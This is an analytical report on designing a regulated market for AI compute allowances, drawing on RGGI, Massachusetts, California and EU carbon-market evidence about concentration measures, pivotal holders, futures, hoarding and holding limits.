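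To discourage exaggeration, the regulator should keep a record of each developer's forecasts and actual use. If A forecast needs of 500, 480 and 520 over three years but used 350 each year, it used 70 percent of its total forecast. The regulator could apply the same percentage to A's next plan, counting a stated need of 500 as 350. New developers would have no record, and established ones might have an honest reason for a sudden change, so both should be able to appeal with evidence such as signed contracts.

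A developer's chips limit how many allowances it can use. If all the chips that A owns, rents or has on order could use at most 400 allowances in a year, a plan that needs 500 is not credible, however detailed. The regulator could check this from a register of chips before A bought any allowances.

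## Measuring concentration and the power to withhold

A large surplus is dangerous only if the other firms cannot manage without it. Regulators often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures how unevenly firms divide a market. It adds up the squares of their percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight, so one firm with 30 percent of the market adds 900 points, while three firms with 10 percent each add 300 in total.

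For RGGI's 72nd auction, in June 2026, Potomac Economics calculated an HHI of 523 from the quantities that 55 bidders asked for. About 19 bidders of equal size would produce the same score. The winners' purchases were slightly less concentrated, with an HHI of about 470. Projected demand is more concentrated than either. The largest compliance entity accounts for 17 percent of it and the next for 15 percent, and the published shares imply an HHI between about 690 and 920.

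In the invented market, the developers' expected needs give a much higher score:

35² + 25² + 20² + 12² + 8² = 2,458

The US antitrust agencies use the HHI to judge mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), so the invented market would have fallen just below it. Five firms of equal size score 2,000, so a market with only five developers would exceed today's threshold even if none of them had a spare allowance.

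The HHI is more useful for showing how a hidden affiliate affects a market. When firms with shares *a* and *b* combine, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. If C turned out to control E, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 8 = 320 points, and the agencies treat an increase of more than 100 as significant.

### Holders the others cannot do without

The regulator can also calculate the HHI from what firms hold. In the earlier example with 1,100 allowances in circulation, A holds 500, B 190, C 150, D 160, E 30 and F 70. The HHI is about 2,810, a modest rise from 2,458. But the HHI does not reflect who needs the allowances. If A and F swapped holdings, it would still be about 2,810, although A would go from having 150 allowances too many to 280 too few.

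A pivotal test instead shows what would happen if one firm refused to sell. B, C and E are short by 160 allowances in total, while A has 150 to spare, F has 70 and D has 40.

| Who withholds | Surplus withheld | Surplus left for sale | Allowances still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 110 | 50 |
| F | 70 | 190 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 220 | 0 |
| D and F together | 110 | 150 | 10 |

Firm A is a pivotal holder because the other firms cannot all meet their obligations without its surplus. If the fund withheld all its allowances, every firm could still meet its obligation. The danger here comes from A, which has the largest obligation, so a screen aimed at funds would miss it.

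There is a quicker way to get the same answer. The market as a whole has 1,100 allowances and needs 1,000, which leaves 100 to spare. A firm is pivotal if its own surplus is larger than that:

allowances missing = firm's surplus − market's surplus

For A, this is 150 − 100 = 50. For F it is negative, so nothing is missing.

Electricity regulators use tests of this kind because power is hard to store and customers barely respond to hourly price changes. On a hot afternoon, even a company with a modest share of the power plants may be able to dictate the price. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission uses a pivotal supplier test to help decide which companies may sell power at market prices. PJM, the largest US grid operator, tests each supplier together with the two largest others when power lines are congested. If the grid cannot meet demand without those three, PJM can limit the tested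 supplier's offer to a level based on its costs.

PJM's version would be too strict for the invented market. Only three firms there have any surplus, so removing three at once would always leave a shortage. Testing pairs makes more sense, and it shows that F could not cause a shortage alone but could if it acted together with D.

A shortage of allowances also differs from a shortage of electricity, because a developer can postpone some experiments, while a grid may have to cut customers off. B, C and E would have to give up the computing that the 50 missing allowances would have covered, and A's power over the price depends on how much that computing is worth to them.

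A could also profit without leaving anyone short. Suppose that allowances expire at the deadline, and that firms have 260 to sell while others need only 160. Competition should then push the price close to zero. If A holds back 100, exactly 160 are left, and buyers may have to pay up to $3 million per allowance, which is what their last unit of compute is worth. A could then sell its other 50 allowances for up to $150 million. Every developer would still meet its obligation, so a regulator that looked only for missed deadlines would not detect the withholding.

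### How much protection a surplus gives

By the same arithmetic, a large private bank makes hoarding difficult. RGGI's surplus fell from 62 million allowances to 48 million during 2025, according to Potomac Economics. A firm would have needed a surplus of more than 48 million to be pivotal at the end of the year.

One investor came closer to being pivotal than RGGI's low HHI might suggest. At least eight investors had bought more than a million allowances each in that year's auctions, and all but one had resold them by December. The ten investors with the largest surpluses held about 40 million allowances, or 23 percent of the total, and nearly all of these belonged to a single firm. That firm must have had compliance obligations, because firms without obligations held only about 4 million allowances in total. Investors with obligations held 37 million in total, so this firm's surplus was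 at least 11 million below the pivotal level.

When a firm holds a large share of the surplus, Potomac Economics examines its other positions and asks whether it has a legitimate business reason for the holding and whether compliance-oriented entities could still get the allowances they need. It found no evidence that hoarding was a significant concern. The timing supports that finding, since in March 2026 companies had to surrender allowances for only half of their 2025 emissions, and they had another year of auctions before full settlement.

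Still, a gap of 11 million is small, because some of the surplus was never for sale. Power companies' ordinary safety margins, perhaps 13 million allowances, would have closed it. Similarly, in the invented market, if D keeps its 40 spare allowances for next year, the surplus that anyone can buy falls from 100 to 60. If A then withheld its spare allowances, the market would be short by 90 instead of 50. F would become pivotal too, because the market would be short by 10 if F withheld instead. A regulator should therefore subtract the allowances that firms have good reason to keep before it relies on a large bank for protection.

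Rules that shrink the bank also make withholding easier. MassDEP's *Quarterly Report on the Electricity Generator Emissions Limits Program* (2026) describes such a rule in Massachusetts's separate carbon market. Each year, if companies bank more than 223,875 allowances, the state cuts the next year's supply by the excess. They banked 707,077 after the 2025 deadline, so the state is selling 483,202 fewer for 2026. If emissions stay at their 2025 level, the market will have about 490,000 allowances to spare this year instead of 970,000, and a company can become pivotal with half as large a surplus. The rule keeps old allowances from weakening the cap, but a compute regulator that copied it would have to watch large holders more closely.

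### Futures and the hoarding screen

A registry shows only the allowances a firm already owns, so RGGI's monitor also looks at open interest, the number of futures and options contracts that traders have not yet settled. Suppose a bank sells 100 futures contracts to a power company, so open interest is 100. The bank has a short position, a commitment to deliver, and the power company has a long position, a commitment to buy. If the power company then sells its contracts to a fund, trading volume reaches 200 contracts, but open interest is still 100, with the bank short and the fund long.

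At the end of March 2026, open interest in RGGI futures and options covered 104 million allowances, compared with 160 million in circulation, according to Potomac Economics. Leaving options aside, the monitor can estimate each firm's position as

allowances in the registry + long futures − short futures

It compares the result with the demand for allowances. In the invented market, if F buys futures from D for D's 40 spare allowances, the registry still shows 70 for F, which is not enough to be pivotal. But with the futures F controls 110, and if it refuses to sell them, the market is 10 allowances short.

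The monitor knows what each firm holds in the registry, but the CFTC's published futures data do not name firms. They give the combined share of the four largest holders and of the next four. In the first quarter of 2026, the top four held at least 46 percent of the long positions in RGGI futures and at least 55 percent of the short ones. These totals cap what any single firm could hold. Suppose the top four hold 46 percent of the long positions and the next four hold 20 percent, an average of 5 percent each. Every firm in the top four must then hold at least 5 percent, so the largest can hold no more than 46 − 15 = 31 percent, or 18.6 million allowances if the contracts cover 60 million. The monitor can add this maximum to a firm's registry holdings. If the total is still well below the market's surplus, the firm is unlikely to be pivotal.

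The screen may miss forwards, which work much like futures contracts but can be arranged privately between two firms without appearing in exchange data. A long position that the screen does find may be only a hedge. The CFTC itself has confidential data on individual transactions and can look further when a total is suspicious.

Large short positions create a different risk, because a trader who has sold futures without owning the allowances must buy them before delivery, and a firm that holds much of the supply can make that expensive. RGGI prices reached record highs in October and November 2025, normally a quiet time of year. Xpansiv reported a market rumor that several large short sellers were having trouble finding allowances to cover their December contracts. Potomac Economics found no anticompetitive conduct in 2025. But a screen that counted only power companies' needs would miss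 short sellers' demand, because short sellers may have no emissions.

### Selling futures to lower an auction price

A firm that plans to buy at auction may want to push the price down instead. Suppose that A plans to buy 350 allowances and expects to pay $3 million each. Shortly before the auction, it sells futures for 100 allowances at $2.8 million each, and the other bidders take the low futures price as a sign that allowances are worth less. If the auction clears at $2.8 million, A saves $70 million. The futures price then returns to $3 million, and A loses $20 million buying back its contracts, for a net gain of $50 million.

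The scheme is profitable only if A can move the price by selling futures for fewer allowances than it plans to buy. If A had to sell futures for 400 allowances, it would lose $80 million on them and save only $70 million at the auction.

That condition is hard to meet in RGGI. Under the 25 percent purchase limit, no bidder could have bought more than about 4.6 million allowances in the June auction, while traders exchanged futures for nearly 3 million a day in the first quarter. The manipulator would have to shift the price with an amount that normally trades in less than two days. Potomac Economics considers other buyers the best protection, since a power company that needs allowances gains by buying futures that are too cheap.

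Bidders do not always follow the futures price. The March 2026 auction cleared about $1 above it. The June auction cleared well below the futures price and pulled it down. According to Xpansiv, futures cost about $45 before the auction, which cleared at $35, and $39.35 afterward.

A compute market would have less protection. With five developers, only four others could buy A's cheap futures, and they might not have the money or the need then. Funds would be the natural buyers, which is another argument for letting them trade. The scheme could also work with actual allowances, which MassDEP warns a company could sell cheaply before an auction to lower the price. In MassDEP's market, unaffiliated companies reported only eight priced trades of allowances for 2025 obligations from the start of that year to the March 2026 deadline. When trades are this rare, one or two cheap sales can be most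 of the price evidence bidders have.

### Testing a market of five to ten developers

The combined share of the four largest firms would be of little use in the invented market because, with only five developers, it is always at least 80 percent. The top four have 92 percent of expected needs and 91 percent of the allowances, so the measure falls slightly even though A has become pivotal. Each firm's share of the total surplus is a better measure. A has 150 of the 260 spare allowances, or 58 percent. Potomac Economics likewise pays special attention when one firm holds much of RGGI's surplus.

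With five developers, the HHI would always exceed a fixed threshold, while with ten it could stay below the threshold even when one firm can leave the others short. Suppose ten developers each need 100 allowances and 1,100 are in circulation. One developer holds 210 and the other nine share the remaining 890. The HHI is only about 1,090, far below the antitrust threshold, yet the nine need 900 and will be 10 short unless the tenth sells. A regulator could still use changes in the HHI to notice that a firm was accumulating allowances, but not to determine whether it held enough to cause a shortage.

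The pivotal test works with any number of developers, and a firm cannot evade it by exaggerating its needs. If A claims to need 420 allowances instead of 350, its surplus falls from 150 to 80. The market's surplus falls by the same amount, from 100 to 30, so A's withholding would still leave the market 50 allowances short. However, the exaggeration makes F look pivotal, because F's 70 spare allowances now exceed the market's surplus of 30.

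Errors in the forecasts for the other developers are more serious. If the regulator's forecasts for B, C and E are a quarter too low, only E appears to be short, by 30 allowances. D alone could supply them, so A appears unable to cause a shortage by withholding. Forecasts based on past use would tend to be too low when developers are growing fast.

Massachusetts shows that comparing holdings with needs can work in a market this small. Only companies with regulated power plants may take part. In its report on the June 2026 auction, Potomac Economics gave no HHI and instead considered whether the winners would need what they bought. MassDEP's quarterly report compares each company's allowances with its average emissions over the past two years. In April, a few companies already had enough for 2026, while the others needed about 3.3 million more. The state still had 3.8 million allowances to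 sell in June and September, enough to cover the shortfall. A compute regulator should also count future auctions held before the deadline, because existing holdings alone could make a shortage look alarming.

The surplus in Massachusetts was only about 500,000 allowances, so a company whose purchases exceeded its own needs by more than that could have left others short. Before the previous deadline, nearly all power plants had spare allowances they could have sold, more than half of the companies traded with one another, and every plant met its obligation. A market with few firms can therefore work well when many of them have allowances to sell, though AI developers have more reason than power companies to refuse to sell to a rival.

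## Whether investors distorted prices in carbon markets

RGGI's market monitor has found no evidence of hoarding, but investors bought about half of the allowances at recent auctions while the price rose steeply. The clearing price rose 69 percent, from $22.25 in September 2025 (RGGI, 2025) to $37.65 in September 2026. The EU had a similar debate about whether speculators were distorting prices after its allowance price more than doubled in 2021.

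### RGGI's price rise in 2026

The year began quietly. Futures slipped from about $28 at the start of January to between $22 and $24 in February. Bidders at the March auction asked for 3.3 times the initial supply, but RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation. The price then took off:

| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | $24.99 | Auction; the year's cost containment reserve sells out |
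| 28 April | Over $42 | Eve of the announcement that Virginia will rejoin on 1 July |
| 4 May | $55.65 | December 2026 futures |
| After 8 May | $37 | Futures after a statement by the states |
| Early June | About $45 | Futures before the auction |
| 3 June | $35.00 | Auction |
| End of June | Near $43 | Resale market |
| 9 September | $37.65 | Auction |
| 16 November | Above $47 | Futures |

In its statement of 8 May, RGGI (2026) observed that futures were above the prices at which the states release extra allowances, and pointed to the surplus of about 60 million already in circulation. It added that a sustained period of high auction prices "may require renewed consideration of improvements." The statement changed no rules, but that hint brought futures down by a third. They soon recovered because traders concluded that the states had very few ways to lower 2026 prices, according to Xpansiv's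 *RGGI Market Update July 2026* (2026).

The June auction set a record but cleared about $10 below the futures price. Aton (2026) reported in *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* that many of the scheme's supporters were relieved, having feared worse. In September the price rose again even though the states sold more allowances. Courtin and colleagues put the proceeds at over $1 billion, which at $37.65 each means at least 26.6 million allowances, about 45 percent more than in June. Some came from Virginia, and about 3.5 million came from set-aside accounts, where states keep allowances they have not put up for auction.

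So far the states have responded by adding supply rather than capping the price. After the June auction, RGGI said the states would start consulting on further measures, and in October it announced extra allowances for the December auction. Caiazza puts the extra allowances at about 2.2 million and reports that the monitor expects only 4 to 6 million to remain in the set-aside accounts after the March 2027 deadline.

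The states had already announced a larger change in July 2025, which will give the cost containment reserve two tiers from January 2027. The first tier's trigger price will rise 7 percent a year from its 2026 level of $18.22, reaching about $19.50 in 2027. The second tier's trigger price will be $29.25 that year. If bids stay near recent prices, the states will start selling from both tiers at the first auction of 2027.

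RGGI scheduled the last auction of 2026 for 2 December. With futures above $47 in mid-November, Caiazza expected it to clear above September's price.

### Virginia's return

Virginia's entry explains part of the rise, but the price was climbing well before the announcement on 29 April. Alpha Inception (2026), a firm that wanted the states to delay Virginia's entry, put the price at over $42 on 28 April. By then, $17 of the $31 increase between the March auction and 4 May had already happened.

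Traders may have been preparing for Virginia's return, which most of them expected in January 2027, but they had known about the plan for some time. Governor Abigail Spanberger announced it to lawmakers in January (Heckt, 2026, *Dominion asks SCC to recoup RGGI costs from customers*), and futures fell in the following weeks. Virginia's needs also do not easily explain the whole jump of early May, because after the states' statement the price dropped below its level on the eve of the announcement, although Virginia was still due to rejoin on the same date. Some buyers had apparently been buying in the hope of a further rise.

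Virginia's return to RGGI did create real demand, though. The state brought about 12.6 million allowances to the last two auctions of the year, including its reserve, but its companies were likely to need more. Dominion, the state's largest power company, projects RGGI costs of about $1.18 billion for its first eight months back in the scheme and the following year, which would buy 25 to 31 million allowances at prices between $37.65 and $47. In June, investors together held about 37 million allowances for investment.

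Dominion has asked its regulator to let it recover the cost from customers, which would add as much as $13 to a monthly bill. A company that expects its customers to pay has less reason to wait for a better price. Dominion could also start buying early. Its utility, Virginia Electric and Power Company, was on the list of potential bidders for the June auction, held four weeks before its obligation began, though the list does not show whether it bid.

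### Data centers and early hedging

Analysts at cCarbon (2026) add a longer-term cause. They argue that data centers are raising demand for power in Virginia as the cap tightens, and that companies are cutting emissions less than the states assumed when they set the cap.

Emissions so far have grown too slowly to account for the spring jump. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update Dec 2025* (2025) estimated that emissions in 2025 were about 2 percent higher than in 2024 and a little over 5 percent higher than in 2023. The argument therefore depends on expected scarcity. Caiazza projects that even if emissions stop growing, the bank of allowances will run out in the third quarter of 2031, or a year later if the states keep selling set-aside allowances. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a price of $47 today is consistent with an expected price of $60 in five years.

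This could justify a high price, but it doesn't explain why the price jumped in April. Traders had known the new caps since the previous July, and they already knew about data centers. Options prices don't suggest that traders expected the jump. Potomac Economics, the market monitor, found that put options, which protect against a fall, implied larger price swings than call options did in the first quarter. It took this to mean that some traders were more worried about a fall than a rise. This evidence is limited, because there were only 54 recorded trades on the main exchange that quarter.

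Alpha Inception's press release attributes the rally to power companies buying allowances for several years of demand from data centers, in a market whose quarterly auctions offer only one vintage. A company that wants allowances for 2029 then competes for the same supply as a company that must surrender them in March. Alpha Inception suggested that RGGI resume selling future vintages in advance and consider a price cap, such as $20.

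The monitor's reports offer some support for this. In June, Potomac Economics believed that companies would probably not use some of their compliance holdings until the next control period. In March, producers and merchants, a CFTC category that includes most power companies, held a larger share of the long positions in 2026 futures than of the short positions. The monitor calls that pattern atypical, and it is what one would expect if power companies were hedging more than usual.

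The $3 discount on December 2027 futures in July suggests that distant scarcity was not the main force in the market, since such scarcity should have made the later contract the more expensive one. A company that only wanted cover for 2027 could have saved money by buying that contract.

The premium for 2026 makes more sense as a shortage ahead of the full settlement due in March 2027. A company that is short of allowances in February cannot wait for the new reserve. Virginia's early return added buyers with the same deadline, which is probably why traders cared much more about the date of its return than about the return itself.

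### Did investors hold back supply?

A shortage with a deadline is also the best time to withhold allowances. Using the monitor's figures, Caiazza reports that the number of allowances held for investment fell from about 60 million to 37 million in the year to June 2026, while investors bought between 43 and 53 percent of the allowances at six auctions. The monitor's own report on the June auction implies a holding of about 39 million.

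The two trends are compatible because investors resell allowances. A firm that hoards to raise the price has to keep allowances off the market, but these firms as a group sold more than they bought. This is evidence against the simple explanation that funds bought up the supply and held it.

It says much less about the spring, because the annual figure hides when the fall took place. Holdings for investment dropped from 58 million in September 2025 to 33 million at the end of March, before most of the price rise. Over the next three months they went up. Adding the auction results gives a rough idea of how many allowances investors released in each quarter:

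| Millions of allowances | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Held for investment at the start | 46 | 33 |
| Bought by investors at auction | 11 | 9 |
| Held for investment at the end | 33 | 37 |
| Released (start + bought − end) | 24 | 5 |

By this estimate, investors released almost five times as much when the auction price was $24.99 as when it was $35.00. Either a hoarder or a speculator who expected the price to keep rising would behave this way.

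There is also a possible innocent explanation. The first quarter includes a surrender deadline and the delivery date for March futures, so investors had many more allowances to hand over. Transfers between unaffiliated firms also fell, from 29 million allowances to about 21 million. The estimate is rough too. A firm with obligations may have set aside some of its purchases for its own plants, and the monitor may have reclassified some firms, so a few million allowances could have changed category without anyone trading them.

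Investors did not hold enough allowances to leave power companies short of what they already owed. Even if one firm had owned all 33 million allowances held for investment in March and refused to sell any, the surplus of about 60 million that the states reported in May would have been enough to make up for them. But that surplus did not account for emissions in the rest of the year or for Virginia's needs. It also included spare allowances that power companies wanted to keep, and buyers in May could buy only from holders who were willing to sell.

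A firm can also move the price without increasing its holdings, by buying futures or by bidding. In June, compliance-oriented entities bid for about 25.5 million allowances and won 9.4 million. If no investor had taken part and everyone else had bid the same way, those entities would have bought the whole supply of 18.3 million at a lower price, because more of their low bids would have succeeded. In that narrow sense, investors raised the auction price. But power companies knew when they bid that they could buy from investors later, and without that option many would have bid for more.

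The investors' profits are equally uncertain. Caiazza calculates that they bought about 33 million allowances at four auctions up to March 2026, at an average of $23.72. If they had sold them all at the following quarter's average resale price of $40.78, they would have received about $563 million more than they paid. Caiazza presents this as an illustration rather than an estimate of actual profit, because nobody has published when these firms sold or what they had promised to deliver at a fixed price.

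Some power companies also gained from the higher price. Caiazza cites the monitor of New York's electricity market, which found that a rise of about $20 in the allowance price increased the marginal cost of generation by about $9 per megawatt-hour. If the electricity price also rises by about $9, the owner of a nuclear plant earns that much more per megawatt-hour without needing any allowances. A company with both nuclear and gas plants could therefore welcome expensive allowances, as Hintermann argued about the EU, and the monitor might still class it as compliance-oriented.

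Most likely, a real shortage before the March 2027 deadline raised the price, and traders who expected it to go higher made the swings larger. The public figures cannot show how much of the increase came from each. They contain no direct sign of manipulation, but quarterly totals would not reveal a short squeeze in the first week of May.

### ESMA's inquiry into the EU market

The EU's allowance price rose from about €33 to about €80 during 2021. Some governments blamed speculators, and the European Commission asked ESMA to investigate. Unlike outside critics of RGGI, ESMA could examine confidential records of individual transactions and positions.

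In its final report of March 2022, ESMA found no major deficiencies in how the EU carbon market worked. Companies outside finance mostly held long positions in futures, as one would expect of firms that must surrender allowances later. Banks and investment firms mostly held short positions, so the largest financial positions were not bets on higher prices. Investment funds did bet on higher prices, but they held a small part of the market.

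ESMA still recommended closer supervision. It wanted better data on who held positions and on chains of related trades, and access to information about the auctions. It also set out two stronger measures for the Commission to consider: limits on the size of positions in carbon derivatives and a single monitor for the whole EU market.

Later reviews describe a similar division of roles. ESMA reported in 2024 that ten participants had bought 90 percent of auctioned allowances. Many of them were banks and traders that supplied allowances to companies that preferred not to bid themselves.

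This concentration is high compared with RGGI's June auction, where 46 bidders won allowances and the largest took 10 percent. But a bank cannot withhold allowances it has already sold through futures. The danger would arise if a few intermediaries held large unsold stocks, or if one failed just before a deadline and left its customers without allowances.

ESMA's findings do not rule out a temporary distortion, since a small group of funds can move the price if most other holders are not selling. But the inquiry shows that the common complaint that banks had bought up allowances to profit from scarcity was wrong about the banks' net position.

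### What price statistics can show

Economists have also looked for speculation in the prices themselves. Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Explosive Trend in EU ETS Prices*, studied an earlier jump, when the EU price roughly tripled in 2018. One of their methods was a test for bubbles. In simplified form, it compares each price with the one before:

*p*ₜ = *ρp*ₜ₋₁ + random change

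In an ordinary market *ρ* is close to 1, so the best guess for next week's price is this week's. If *ρ* is above 1, each rise leads to a larger one. With a weekly *ρ* of 1.02, the price doubles in 35 weeks. Friedrich and colleagues found a long period of such explosive growth that began in March 2018, when the EU adopted a reform to reduce the surplus of allowances. They concluded that the reform had set off speculation.

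The test detects a pattern, but its cause is open to interpretation. Suppose traders think a reform has a 10 percent chance of taking full effect, which would add €20 to the value of an allowance. The prospect of reform then adds €2 to the price. If the chance rises to 20, 40 and 80 percent in successive months, the added amount doubles each month to €4, €8 and €16, as it might in a bubble, even though every trader has valued the allowance correctly.

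Another approach is to explain the price with economic data and see what remains. *Causes of the EU ETS Price Drop* (Koch, Fuss and colleagues, 2014) tested the effects of economic activity, renewable energy and other influences on demand. Economic activity and the growth of wind and solar power had a clear effect, but about 90 percent of the variation in price changes remained unexplained. Much of that may reflect changing beliefs about future policy, which such a model cannot measure, so it should not all be attributed to speculation.

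Large price changes need not involve speculators. In *Emissions Trading with Rolling Horizons*, Quemin and Trotignon (2021) modeled EU companies that plan only a limited number of years ahead, and found that this model reproduced past prices and banking better than one with unlimited foresight. If companies in such a market start to look further ahead, they want to bank more allowances immediately, and the price jumps. The claim that RGGI's power companies began to hedge several years of demand in early 2026 is an explanation of this kind.

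A third method compares trading volume with open interest. The idea is that speculators buy and sell quickly, which adds to volume, while hedgers keep their contracts, which adds to open interest. A high ratio of volume to open interest therefore suggests speculation. Lucia, Mansanet-Bataller and Pardo (2015) used this ratio in *Speculative and Hedging Activities in the European Carbon Market* and found the most speculation in the EU market's second phase, from 2008 to 2012, and in the first quarter of each year.

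Potomac Economics publishes the figures needed to work out a similar ratio for RGGI:

| Quarter | Futures traded (millions) | Open interest at the end (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 123.5 | 89.1 | 1.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 206.0 | 96.4 | 2.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 167.5 | 96.5 | 1.7 |

Trading was faster in early 2026 than a year before, which is consistent with speculators playing a larger role. But the ratio was highest in late 2025, when the auction price was still below $27, and had fallen by the time the price rose sharply. Some of that autumn's volume came from the December contract, which many traders replace with a later one before it expires. Hedgers do this too, so the ratio overstates speculation at such times.

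None of these studies settles whether investors distorted prices in the EU carbon market, and they disagree mostly about what to infer from similar facts. Transaction records are better evidence than prices because they show who was buying, though not what the buyer knew or intended.

### Reading a price jump in a compute market

Comparing futures prices would also work well for compute allowances. If allowances for delivery this December cost much more than those for next December, developers are short of allowances for the coming deadline, and a holder who refuses to sell can do the most damage. A regulator could see this shortage in futures prices before it knew who was responsible, if enough futures were traded to make the prices reliable.

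The statistical tests would be of little use in a new compute market, which might have only four auctions a year and a handful of private trades. The EU studies had years of frequent prices. Carbon researchers can also compare the price with weather, fuel costs and industrial output. The corresponding information for compute, such as news of a promising experiment or a change in the date of a training run, is mostly secret.

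Secrecy also makes the timing of price changes weaker evidence. RGGI's traders learned of Virginia's early return from a public announcement, so researchers can compare prices before and after it. Suppose developer A in the invented market discovers a better training method, buys 60 extra allowances, and announces the result two months later. The price rises before any public news, as it would if a fund had tried to corner the market. Only A's own records could show that it bought the allowances to use them.

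A regulator should be especially careful in interpreting falling holdings. In the invented market with 1,100 allowances, developers need 1,000 and the fund F holds 70. The market's surplus is 100, so the developers can manage without F's allowances. A new product then raises their needs to 1,050, and F sells 10 allowances at a high price. F now holds only 60, but the market's surplus has shrunk to 50, so the developers cannot all meet their obligations unless F sells at least 10 more.

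## Holding limits and surveillance for a compute market

A developer that buys up to its purchase limit at every auction can still build a stockpile. To prevent this, a holding limit caps how many allowances a firm and its affiliates may own at any one time, whether they bought them at auction or from another firm, or received them for free.

### California's holding limit

California's carbon market has a holding limit that rises with the year's supply. In millions of allowances, the formula is

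holding limit = 0.1 × 25 + 0.025 × (year's supply − 25)

The supply for 2013, the first year of California's market, was 162.8 million allowances, so the holding limit was 2.5 + 3.4 = 5.9 million, or 3.7 percent of the total. A large oil company may owe far more than that. California therefore lets firms with obligations keep allowances beyond this limit in their compliance accounts, up to an amount based on their verified emissions. Firms cannot withdraw allowances from those accounts to sell them.

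In the invented market, 3.7 percent of a year's supply is 37 allowances, so even E, the smallest developer, would need an exemption to operate. If each firm may instead hold its expected need plus 37, then in the example with 1,100 allowances in circulation, A must sell 113 of its 500, F must sell 33 of its 70, and D must sell 3 of its 160. Those 149 allowances nearly cover the 160 that B, C and E lack. There would be a shortage only if A, D and F all refused to sell any more, and it would be only 11 allowances.

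This works only if the regulator knows what each firm needs. If the exemption followed last year's audited use, a developer that used 80 units and now needs 240 could hold only 117 allowances. It would have to buy the rest during the year, which is little help for a training run that uses most of its allowances at the start. An exemption based on forecasts avoids this problem but rewards firms for exaggerating their needs.

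California's one-way accounts discourage some of that exaggeration, because a firm that overstates its need cannot resell the extra allowances at a profit. But if A wants to keep allowances from its rivals, locking them away does that. A compute regulator would need the power to release locked allowances when the run they were meant for does not start.

Holding limits can also make prices less stable. In *Elements of Emission Market Design*, Shobe, Holt and Huetteman (2014) tested California's rules in a laboratory market. Tight holding limits greatly reduced banking, which left traders with fewer allowances to sell when supply was short. Prices varied more between periods, and the market became less efficient.

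In the earlier banking example, firms that could bank freely carried about 90 allowances from a year of low demand into a year of high demand, and the price rose only from $3.90 million to $4.10 million. If a tight limit let them carry only 40, the price would rise from $3.40 million to $4.60 million. Developers would lose useful computing in the second year because firms could not save enough allowances in the first.

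The limit would also restrict honest hedgers. C, which needs 200 allowances this year and holds another 120 for a run in 18 months, would have to sell 83 of them and hope to buy them back in time. A holding limit could allow this kind of hedging by counting allowances for a run with a set date as part of the firm's need, provided someone checks that the run is real.

### Expiry dates and limits on banking

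The regulator could instead let firms hold as many allowances as they like but make the allowances expire. A carbon allowance covers one ton whenever its owner uses it, but a compute allowance can train a more capable model the longer it is held, because developers keep finding better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, 10 allowances saved for two years can train a model that would take 360 today. A regulator worried about dangerous models therefore has a reason, absent in carbon markets, to limit banking.

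However, an expiry date encourages waste. If B still has 30 spare allowances one week before they expire and nobody wants to buy them, B will use them on any job worth more than the cost of the chip time. B would save them if banking were allowed. The regulator has to choose between allowing some low-value computing now and allowing a more capable model later.

A milder rule would make old allowances cover less compute instead of cancelling them. If last year's allowance covered only half a unit, A and C would each lose half of what they carried over. C could avoid the loss if the regulator sold some of next year's allowances in advance. C would buy those for its run and leave this year's supply to developers that need it now. Advance sales would need their own holding limit, or A could stockpile next year's allowances instead.

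Massachusetts limits banking in its own carbon market by cutting the next year's supply when companies carry over too many allowances. That rule would work badly against a single stockpiler. If developer A banks 100 allowances and the regulator sells 100 fewer the next year, the other developers face a smaller auction while A's banked allowances become more valuable. A limit on how many allowances each developer may bank would put the burden on the stockpiler instead.

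### A duty to use or sell

The regulator could also require firms to use their surplus allowances or offer them for sale by a certain date. If the rule didn't limit the asking price, a firm could comply and still keep its allowances by asking more than anyone would pay, such as $50 million each. To prevent that, the regulator could run the sale itself, accept the highest bids above a published minimum, and pass the money to the owners.

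Suppose each developer may keep a safety margin of 10 percent of its need. A would then offer 115 allowances, D would offer 28 and F would offer 70, for a total of 213. The developers that are short need only 160, so competition would push the price down toward the minimum. A would still be paid for what it sold, but it would have less protection against a later change in its plans.

The timing of a compulsory sale matters more for compute than for carbon. A power company can use an allowance to cover emissions it has already produced, so an offer a week before the surrender deadline still helps. A developer may need months to train a model and cannot start until it knows it can get the allowances. The sale would therefore have to take place early in the year, when forecasts are least reliable.

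If firms can choose between using and selling their allowances, A could also use 150 units on pointless experiments, as the large firm does in Hahn's model, and its rivals would never get them. The regulator could require A to offer those allowances for sale before exceeding its forecast use, but this would also slow down a research team with a promising new idea.

### Keeping out firms that owe nothing

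Massachusetts admits only companies with regulated power plants to its own market, and a compute regulator could similarly admit only developers. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) argues for including hedge funds and other speculators in the market for compute itself, because they would spread risk and make compute easier to trade. Buyers would also take less risk if they could resell compute, and the market would therefore attract investment in data centers. This argument is weaker for allowances, because investment cannot increase their supply under a fixed cap.

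Even so, excluding funds could make hoarding easier. In the market with 1,100 allowances, A is pivotal and F, which holds 70, is not. If F had to leave the market and A bought its allowances, A's surplus would grow from 150 to 220, and the other developers' shortfall without that surplus would grow from 50 to 120. A low holding limit for funds would keep F small but leave it in the market as one of the few alternatives to A.

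### Positions outside the allowance registry

A developer can use its allowances only if it also has chips to run. Suppose B has the 250 allowances it needs, but A has rented so much cloud capacity that B can find chips for only 200 units of computing. B now has 50 idle allowances, which A could then buy cheaply. A monitor that saw only the registry would question B for stockpiling, even though A caused the shortage, because A's allowance account may look ordinary.

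Cloud contracts can also hide who controls allowances. A provider might sell a developer two years of computing with the necessary allowances included. The allowances would stay in the provider's account, but the developer would control their use. If A had such a contract for 100 units, the registry would understate its position by 100.

Most large compute contracts are private. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly agree on prices privately and dominant companies may be able to influence those prices. A compute monitor would need the power to read the contracts, since published prices would leave out most of the market.

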